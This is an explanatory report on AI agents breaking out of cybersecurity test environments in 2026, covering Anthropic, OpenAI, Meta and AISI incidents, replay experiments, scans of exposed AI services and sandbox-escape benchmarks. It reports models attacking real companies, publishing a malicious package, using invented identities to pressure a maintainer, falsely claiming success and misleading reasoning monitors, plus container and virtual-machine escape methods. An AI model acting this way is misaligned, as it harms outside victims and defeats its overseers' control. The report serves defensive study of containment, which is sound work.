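Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs of one exercise. After failing to find the flag on the intended target, it searched more widely and came across the company, whose name was nearly the same as that of the exercise's fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the model deleted a user's account in one run. The model's container had direct internet access, so blocking its egress would have stopped the attack.

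Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside its exercise that gave it internet access. It spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and eventually succeeded. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Blocking egress would have protected all 15 systems. Keeping live credentials out of the scanner would also have limited the damage, as at Hugging Face.

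An internal Anthropic research model reached the internet through its target machines, which had unrestricted access. After the target shut down automatically at 24 hours, the model searched for it elsewhere. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The fourth Anthropic case is the oldest. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. It tried seven more times. It also found the indirect path through the exercise's machines, gained administrator access to an outsider's computer, and read one person's personal information.

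OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). The name came from Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, whose unnamed source also said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

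| Model | When it ran | What was set up wrongly | What it reached | How the laboratory found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Between April and July 2026 | Direct internet access; target's name matched a real company's | A company's user records and credentials | Anthropic's review in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July 2026 | Credentials in the exercise opened a route to the internet | 15 systems that installed its package; one security company's database | Anthropic's review in July |
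| Anthropic research model | Between April and July 2026 | Target machines had internet access; target shut down after 24 hours | One company's application | Anthropic's review in July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Same route through the exercise's machines; the command to abandon the task failed | An outsider's computer and one person's data | Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR in August |
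| OpenAI model | Not stated | Internet access; target's name matched a real domain | A website and credentials to operate it | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | Internet access | Another company's internal systems | Not stated |

### When an invented name is real

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how a fictional target came to share its name with a real domain. The exercise simulated a dishonest employee trying to get data from a medium-sized company's production database. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name does not match an existing company or website, but its staff missed the real domain, which was little known. The model's instructions gave the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where the model should find the target.

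The model had instructions to attack a fictional company, and because egress was open, a search for that company could lead to a real public website with a matching name. Opus 4.7 recognised the website as real but took the matching name as a sign that it was part of the exercise. Blocking egress would have made the coincidence harmless, because no program in the environment could have reached the real site.

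Somebody can register the matching domain after the name is first checked, so Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run. A search for exact matches can also miss similar names. In one run, a model moved on to a different website with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

Test designers could use domain endings such as .test and .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. This would make the exercise less realistic, and a model could still search for the company by name.

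The Mythos 5 exercise had the reverse problem. A document in it told the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on the real PyPI. Anyone with internet access could register that name and publish a package under it, and open egress gave the model that access. An egress block guards against both problems, even for names nobody thought to check.

Irregular attributes all the disclosures after 30 July to the same underlying issue, arising from a single exercise. OpenAI's and Meta's models therefore probably attacked the same domain as Opus 4.7, or one with a similar name. But Anthropic's cases involved several different exercises, so Irregular's description does not fit all of them, and fixing the one domain name would have left the other routes open.

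### How far misconfiguration explains the attacks

Irregular told the news outlet Semafor that the events were not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The evidence supports this. None of the models had to break a sealed boundary to reach the internet, unlike OpenAI's agents in July, which used a previously unknown flaw. Once online, Anthropic's models got into real systems through basic weaknesses such as weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints. Anthropic believes none of its cases would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

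The term "misconfiguration" covers several mistakes, not all of them Irregular's. The broken command for abandoning a task was in Anthropic's software. Anthropic also attributes the open network to a "misunderstanding" between the two firms. Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, so a laboratory could not assume that Irregular's environments were offline. Either firm could have discovered that the network was open by checking it before the tests began.

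The open network also does not explain why the models attacked what they found. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But the rate may be much higher among runs with an impossible task, since in three of Anthropic's four cases the model started looking elsewhere after it had failed to reach or solve its intended target.

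To study the models' choices, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed some of the evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the real website in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record of a long-established business barely changed that rate. A notice on the site forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and those actions were mostly limited to reading. A direct instruction that access was prohibited cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission but rarely checked whether it had permission.

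Mythos 5 was harder to deter. When it was about to commit to the package plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of a real network and 88% with them. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. A clear statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload.

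The research model may have stopped by chance, since it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. But when its instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was offline. Together with the early Opus 4.6's failed attempts to quit, this suggests that a working way to give up would have prevented some of the attacks.

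These results led Anthropic to revise its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each result in isolation, they judged that 79% of the results from its run came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

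The replays have limits. They start partway through a run, so a model may just continue what the transcript began. In longer replays, another Claude model invents the results of the tested model's actions. Still, the large differences between conditions are good evidence that the models' choices mattered.

The companies also disagree about how much the models' abilities mattered. Irregular says the attacked domain was so poorly protected that the case shows nothing notable about any particular model. OpenAI attributes the incidents to test settings "combined with the advancing capabilities of the recent models". Both can be right, because the attacks were simple but may have required persistence. Anthropic's models kept working for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and an agent that gave up sooner might never have found the open route. A deployer who upgrades to a more persistent agent should therefore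 recheck settings that caused no trouble with the old one.

Instructions can't replace an egress block. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if it had come three turns earlier.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

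- block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own service, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access;
- confirm that each task can be solved;
- state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment;
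- monitor runs as they happen and end any that leave the permitted scope.

The rule on phrasing addresses a weakness in the earlier tests. A model told it has no internet access may conclude that any website it reaches is simulated. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the network turns out to be open.

Irregular disabled the affected exercise, is expanding its manual reviews and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. According to Semafor, Irregular has also cut off all internet access for the models it tests. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and stopping rules. The storage company Scality (2026) reported in August that Meta was investigating and planned to publish a retrospective.

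### Incidents that nobody noticed

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic and Irregular had not detected them either until OpenAI's announcement prompted the search. Anthropic began looking on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, using evidence already in its records.

That first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a group of transcripts with internet access, including the January case. Anthropic found them in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

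Irregular points out that logs from hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security tools flag legitimate work. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Recording outgoing connections would have been a simpler check. In an environment that should be offline, any connection to an unexpected public address shows that something is wrong, regardless of the model's reasoning.

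The companies' accounts are good evidence that the network was open, since the laboratories and Irregular agree on it and the admission embarrasses all of them. The accounts are weaker evidence of who was to blame and how much damage was done, because Irregular has a commercial reason to play down the events, the laboratories have a reason to blame Irregular, and outsiders cannot check with victims whose names are not public. Anthropic also made corrections to its September report a day after publishing it, including changing the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's cases independently, with access to staff and transcripts.

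Meta has published the least. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company to question its sandboxing, real-time detection and rules for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

The six cases are therefore a minimum. A few companies found them by searching their records or hearing from a shared supplier. A laboratory that has not searched its own records cannot conclude that its tests stayed contained just because no one has complained.

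## What internet scans show about exposed AI services

The July intrusion involved one open application on Modal, and the incident reports can't show how many others there are. Internet scans have found thousands of AI services open to strangers. But most of these run on people's own machines or on ordinary cloud servers, so the counts are only indirect evidence about vendor sandboxes.

### How a scan works

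A scan begins by finding machines that respond. On a fast connection, the program ZMap can probe every address in IPv4, the internet's older and smaller address system, in under an hour (Padilla, 2026, *Exposed by Design*). Many researchers skip this step and query Shodan, Censys or FOFA, search engines that index the results of such scans.

The scanner then has to recognise the software from its reply. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) identified each program by its usual port, page title, headers and browser icon. It found 320,102 public services across 15 AI programs as of April 2025.

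A scan match identifies only a candidate server. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and use outside tools, and found 28,715 candidates. They tried to open an MCP session with each, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found one mistake.

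Finally, the scanner sends a harmless request without a password or key. If the service gives a useful answer, it is open to anyone. Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 of their servers, about 41%, offered tools without authentication.

### Reachable, open and able to run code

Scan reports often call a service "exposed" if it responds, even if it requires a password. On 31 January 2026, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act in its owner's email and calendar. Most of them could be reached from the internet but required a token to use.

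An open service may also be unable to run a stranger's code. If Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, is left open, an outsider can use the owner's computing power or delete models. But the outsider would normally need a software flaw or a connected tool to run other programs on the machine.

Researchers rarely test for code execution, because that means running a command on someone else's machine. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* lists the tools that servers advertised, and about 90 servers offered one with a name like "run_command". Censys did not try any of these tools and warns that some may not work or may require a separate key.

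MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of open OpenClaw control interfaces in January. The researcher gained administrator access inside a container by sending requests to the agent through its chat window. This is direct evidence that the danger is real for some OpenClaw installations, but it does not show what share of the reachable ones were affected.

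### Why one scan found such different rates

*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, a report by Benjamin Marr of the security company Intruder, counts the reachable installations of each of four AI programs and those that required no login. The report is undated but mentions OpenClaw's security problems of early 2026. Intruder rounded the totals down, so the true no-login rates may be slightly lower than those below.

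| Program | Use | Reachable | Open | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running language models | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | About 32% |
| Langflow | Building agent workflows | More than 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise | Building agent workflows | More than 2,650 | 92 | About 3.5% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | More than 12,000 | 24 | About 0.2% |

The rate for Ollama is about 160 times the rate for Open WebUI. The most likely explanation is the software's defaults. Ollama has no login of its own, and its maintainers do not plan to add one, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). An owner who makes a server public has to put separate protection in front of it. Hou and colleagues found the same contrast in earlier data, with Ollama servers answering more than 35% of requests sent without credentials and Open WebUI servers answering less than 0.1%.

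The Ollama rate may be too low. Marr sent the word "Hello" to servers that had listed a model and counted those that replied. But a server that lists its models to a stranger is already partly open, and one that doesn't reply may just be slow or broken.

Marr also says the rate is rising, because Cisco found 18% in September 2025. That comparison is weak unless both companies sampled servers the same way, and Marr's sample was unusual because it came from website names.

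The lower rates can still include serious cases. Some of the open Flowise installations belonged to organisations in government and finance. One of these installations had tools for writing files and running code, and its agent could use many saved credentials. An outsider could have misused those credentials through the agent, even though Flowise hid their values.

### Tool servers and OpenClaw

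Censys began scanning for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses, and by 6 May it had more than 21,000. Some of that rise probably came from the new scanner finding servers that were already online when scanning began.

Estimates of how many MCP servers are open depend on how "open" is defined. Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common system for granting access to an account. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but a server without OAuth can still require a key. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credentials, the figure was 106 of 464, or about 23%. Zhou and colleagues found 41%, but the two studies collected their servers differently.

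Padilla also reports 687 openly available tools for running system commands among 640 servers. Censys had earlier reported 687 services that offer control of a system, in a much larger dataset. The match is too odd to treat one figure as confirming the other.

The OpenClaw counts changed even faster. In February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard reported control panels at 28,663 addresses. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the company first found 24,034 installations by page title, then 40,214 by browser icon, so part of the increase came from a better way of recognising the software. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the count had passed 135,000 by 12 February. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites a figure of about 500,000 for late March.

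The share at risk is harder to establish. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, which would let an attacker run programs on them. That is 45% of the addresses or 32% of the installations, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company considered 63% of deployments exploitable. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* later put the vulnerable share at 35.4%. The late-March figures in *ASTELD* include just over 15,000 directly exploitable installations, or about 3%.

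An installation can also be vulnerable without being open. One of the three flaws Techzine lists can be exploited only if the owner clicks a malicious link. The January update fixes all three flaws, but an installation with no login stays open until its owner adds one.

### Duplicates, decoys and unknown owners

Published counts of Ollama servers range from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. In February 2026, LeakIX found 12,269 with no authentication. In May, the security company Cyera put the number of publicly accessible servers at more than 300,000, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

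Much of the difference between counts comes from how long researchers collect data. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Home internet connections often change address, so one computer can appear as several hosts in a long study. For a deployer who wants to know how many servers are open today, a count from a single date is more useful.

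Counting addresses can also understate the number of deployments, because one address can serve many customers. Censys found 177 MCP services at a single address, which an address count would have recorded as one. A count of services, however, may include copies of one project as separate deployments.

Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to record attacks. Censys found 18 hosts that appeared to offer a company's production settings and keys, but concluded that they were probably decoys or made-up tests. A scanner that only matches names and replies would count them as serious exposures.

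Scans seldom identify the owner of an exposed AI service. An address may show that a server is in Amazon's cloud, but not which customer rents it. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16 to 19% of the hosts in its study, depending on the method. Not knowing the owner makes it hard to send a warning, or to tell a company's live system from a student's project.

The contents of exposed servers are usually unknown too. When Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of open MCP servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One let anyone query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The number of open servers therefore doesn't show how many data breaches are likely.

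### Applications on shared platforms

Scanning by IP address works well when each service has its own address. But hosting platforms commonly put many customers' applications behind the same few addresses, so a scan that uses only the address may get an error page and miss the application. In Censys's data, 38.5% of MCP services answered only when the request included the right host name.

Marr built a list of hosts to scan from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates issued to websites. The search covered names beginning with "ai" or "llm" and names linked to popular AI programs. It produced about 2 million hosts, which Marr calls "merely a slice" of what exists. It would have missed an application with a long random name. It could also have missed applications on a platform that covers all its customers with one wildcard certificate, because their individual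 names need not appear in the logs.

Padilla's study comes closest to a scan of shared platforms. It combined 11 sources, including code repositories and MCP directories where developers publish their servers' addresses, and covered servers on Vercel, Railway, Fly.io and Hugging Face Spaces. But it looked only for MCP servers, and Padilla does not name Modal among the platforms.

Of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers three days later, though some may have been down only briefly. Scans could easily miss a sandbox that runs for only a few minutes.

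No scan counting open applications on Modal or similar sandbox platforms appears to have been published since the July intrusion. Such a scan would be difficult because, to detect a custom application like the one OpenAI's agents used, a scanner would have to know its name, work out what kind of request it expects, and submit code to it. The agents still found that application, so applications that are hard to count can be found.

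Modal is better placed to make a first count because it can see which Web Functions its customers publish without Modal's token check. Some of those functions will have their own login.

### Who is looking for open services

Decoys show that strangers look for AI services. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation Ollama servers with no real model behind them for *OllamaDrama*, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the servers logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

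About 79% of the requests only asked for information such as the software version or the available models. Many others asked the model to do a simple sum or repeat a word, probably to check that it was working. But some callers tried to read cloud credentials through the metadata service, install cryptocurrency-mining software, or get the model to read and write files.

The total number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent more than 63,000 requests, while a typical caller sent two or three to a decoy. Some of the traffic also came from legitimate research scanners.

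*Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions on GreyNoise's Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign tried to make the servers connect to machines the attackers controlled. Blocking egress to destinations not on an allowlist would stop those connections, even if the owner had left the server open.

Scanners also probe ordinary websites for AI services. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined two weeks of logs from a small web host that ran no AI services. About 200 requests targeted MCP servers, open models, or the passwords and settings of AI tools. Attempts to open an MCP session came from 49 addresses, more than any other kind of probe in the logs. Some of these attempts may have come from researchers, since Censys also opens MCP sessions in its scans.

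A deployer who puts an open AI service on its own public address should therefore expect strangers to find it. The evidence is weaker for an application with a long random name on a shared platform, because the decoys did not imitate one. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack third parties, but the decoys could not run code, whereas the application on Modal could.

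## What experiments show about agents leaving sandboxes

Internet scans show which services anyone can reach, but not whether an agent would leave its sandbox to use them. Some researchers have told agents to escape and measured whether they could. Others have given agents other tasks and checked whether they went beyond their permitted limits. An agent that escapes easily when told to may rarely try otherwise, so the escape rate from the first kind of experiment does not predict how often an agent will leave its sandbox during other work.

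### Agents told to escape

*AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security, reports a test by the security company Escape. Its researchers put agents in eleven containers and told them to read a file on the host machine. Nine containers had a configuration mistake, such as excessive privileges. The other two were correctly hardened, one of which ran under gVisor. The researchers told the agents that the exercise was authorised and that they had to leave the container, but not what was wrong with it. Each attempt had a budget of $2.

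Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped the ninth. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, escaped five, each on its first try, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. No agent escaped either hardened container.

One escape is enough to prove a configuration unsafe, so the results for the misconfigured containers are convincing. The results for the hardened containers are weaker evidence. Opus 5 had three runs on each, and if the other models had one, each container was tested only six times, too few to rule out an occasional escape. The stronger models also stopped after 7 to 22 tries within a run when they couldn't find a way out.

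*Escape* concludes that safety training and careful prompting mattered far less than expected. But the prompt told the models that the exercise was authorised, so their safety training gave them little reason to refuse. The test therefore can't show how much safety training restrains an agent that nobody has asked to escape.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger public benchmark built by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness in a container or the software around it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still confined. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt.

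GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped their sandboxes in about half of their attempts. They did well on weaknesses that a security professional could exploit within half an hour, and succeeded in 40% of attempts on medium-difficulty tasks. Neither solved any of the hardest tasks. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

Less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the larger budget. It crashed its own sandbox in all 14 of its failed attempts, so deployers should investigate unexplained crashes as possible escape attempts.

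A low score on the benchmark does not always mean low ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out. Some models also falsely claimed success, including DeepSeek-R1, which did so in 87% of the failed attempts that Marchand and colleagues checked for false claims. They counted an escape only if the agent produced a secret text stored outside the container, which is much better evidence than the agent's own report.

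While the researchers were developing the escape test, models also found four routes out that the researchers had not planned or known about. Two relied on default login details in the surrounding virtual machine, which the researchers then replaced or disabled.

### Virtual machines under attack

The Oxford and AISI benchmark does not cover escapes from virtual machines. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes such a test at the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine running on QEMU and the Linux kernel's own virtualisation software. It succeeded three times:

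- The first escape used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel, which an update would have fixed.
- After Dinaburg had fully updated the machine, the agent used flaws that were already public but whose fixes had not reached the packaged software.
- After Dinaburg had rebuilt QEMU from its latest source code, the agent found several flaws that nobody had reported.

The agent worked for hours with little guidance, and Dinaburg's main job was to restart the machine when the host's kernel froze. Dinaburg concludes that a virtual machine alone can no longer be assumed to contain a sufficiently advanced agent. One tester's experience on one computer can't establish a success rate, but it shows that installing updates promptly was not enough to contain the agent on that machine.

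A claim that a sandbox held means little unless it comes with the model and the budget used to test it. Escape's hardened containers held and Dinaburg's virtual machine did not, but Dinaburg used a specialised model and gave it hours, while Escape spent at most $2 per attempt. These results therefore don't show that containers are the stronger barrier. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose steadily each time they multiplied the token budget, at least until the newer models began crashing their sandboxes.

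Many vendors use Firecracker, which has far less code than QEMU for an attacker to exploit. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained. It recommends fast patching and virtualisation software that exposes as little as possible to the guest.

Limiting egress may also help isolation. Dinaburg's agent fetched code and research papers while it worked. An agent without internet access would have to rely on the information it already had about recent flaws, although that may be enough for a capable model.

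Hardening can also make a flaw unreachable before anyone knows about it. Help Net Security describes a Linux kernel flaw, about nine years old, that Tencent found with help from an AI system. In one setup, the flaw lets code in a virtual machine write into the host's QEMU program. On four of the five Linux distributions Tencent tested, ordinary users could reach the flaw only because the system gave all users access to a device they did not need.

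### Routine work with a way out

Anthropic's Siren experiment tests whether agents escape a sandbox when nobody asks them to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, this could be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some prompts stress urgency, but none includes a request or permission to leave. The experiment uses 26 kinds of weakened sandbox, including Docker and gVisor containers and virtual machines, all inside a hardened outer sandbox.

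In these scenarios, the Claude 5.5 models and Claude Mythos 5.2 reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox 21 to 32% of the time. Anthropic separately counts cases in which a model used what it found without a reasonable justification. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that rate as 0.6 to 1.6% for the latest models, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5, across more than 1,700 scenarios.

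The higher rate matters more for containment because a deployer with private data outside the sandbox would want to know about every attempt to reach it. The lower rate depends on Anthropic's view of what counts as justified. Neither rate estimates how often agents leave sandboxes in ordinary use, because every scenario contained a weakness and a reason to exploit it.

Anthropic does not fully know why its newer models do better. It thinks training on examples about respecting boundaries may have helped. If so, the models may do worse in situations that don't resemble their training.

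Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. For the newest models, they fell to about 2% of scenarios or less. Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command before it ran. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models tested.

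A deployer can add such instructions in minutes, but they don't replace fixing the sandbox. In Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, a reminder about scope had much less effect on Mythos 5 just three turns after it was given.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet.

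In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The agents did not break out of their virtual machines or try to. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them to use it only for that. Egress rules that allowed downloads from listed sites but blocked posts and uploads would probably have stopped most of these actions.

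The overall rate was about 8%, but it varied widely between models. Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 attempts and accounted for nine of the ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made 35 attempts and accounted for the tenth, and the other five models made 44 attempts and accounted for none. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs might have gone differently if the agents had been unable to leave anything behind.

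The conditions were unusual too. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs with the right instructions, so the mistake only partly explains their behavior.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July 2026, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and will require a reason each time it grants internet access. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations.

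### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI also found that difficult tasks pushed agents to exceed their permitted limits in the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were thus about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task there as one that some model had solved.

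Extra time may be part of the cause, along with difficulty, because agents can spend longer on tasks they cannot solve. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer. Raising an agent's time limit may therefore give it more opportunity to probe the sandbox.

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent's browser had administrator rights that the task did not require, and the agent used them to take control of its environment and change the time. The training system rewarded it for completing the task. Removing those rights would have closed that route. This kind of probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion.

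The exercise had nothing to do with hacking, so deployers can't assume agents that only fill in forms or edit spreadsheets will stop when a tool is missing.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside the task while working on the same benchmark. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than a factor of 100 when the models ran with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of an OpenAI product. OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its coding agent, in another. It does not give the rates themselves, so it is unclear how many cases remained.

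The finding is encouraging for users of OpenAI's own products, but a deployer who builds a different harness and writes other instructions can't count on the same reduction. OpenAI compared its products with the lighter prompts it uses for research, and a deployer's setup could resemble either.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mostly assesses other people's arguments on that question. Green starts from the OpenAI incident and criticises the company's security team for not acting on the early signs and for rebuilding the package service in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

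These facts can support two opposing conclusions. One is that sandboxing works if operators patch promptly, close unnecessary routes and act on alerts. Escape's hardened containers fit this view. The other is that operators always miss something, and that agents have become persistent enough to find it. Dinaburg's result supports the second view, because the agent got out of a fully updated machine.

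Dinaburg's result is the stronger evidence about highly capable agents that are trying to escape, and an ordinary virtual machine should not be the only barrier against them. But a stronger barrier would have made little difference in AISI's case, because the agents used internet access that AISI had given them.

### A filter that survives an escape

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, assumes that an agent may take over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel. Its design puts the agent in one virtual machine and the software that enforces the agent's network and file rules in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host.

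The agent's virtual machine has no network connection of its own. To reach a website, the agent sends a request to a second machine, which checks the destination and the type of request against the deployer's policy. If the policy allows the request, the second machine adds any credentials, opens the connection and passes the data back. An agent that broke out of a container into its virtual machine would therefore still not have the real credentials or be able to turn off the policy check.

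The second machine also logs each connection in an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger has stored its record. If an agent later took over the second machine too, it could not erase that record.

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with the same agent software running in a single virtual machine.

| Measure | Single virtual machine | Airlock |
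|---|---|---|
| Average time per agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds; 95.0 with the outside ledger |
| Local processing per task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Bulk data transfer | Baseline | 51 to 70% slower |

Although bulk transfers ran at half speed or less, tasks without the ledger took only about 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the AI model. Network-heavy tasks took about 9% longer. The slowdown could be greater for an agent that moves large datasets.

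These figures come from 12 tasks, repeated six times, on a small development board. Airlock's design needs an Arm processor feature that no commercial chip offered at the time, so the board imitated it in software. The evaluation measured speed, and the security claims for Airlock are based on an analysis of the design rather than on attacks by agents.

Airlock also does not cover the misuse of permitted services, so the deployer would still have to rule out indirect paths.

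### Applying the results to another sandbox

The container tests matter most to deployers who configure their own containers. A customer of a microVM vendor cannot make most of the mistakes that Escape and the Oxford and AISI researchers planted, because the vendor controls the host. Dinaburg's result is a reason to ask the vendor how quickly it installs kernel fixes, but it does not show that a particular vendor's microVMs would fail.

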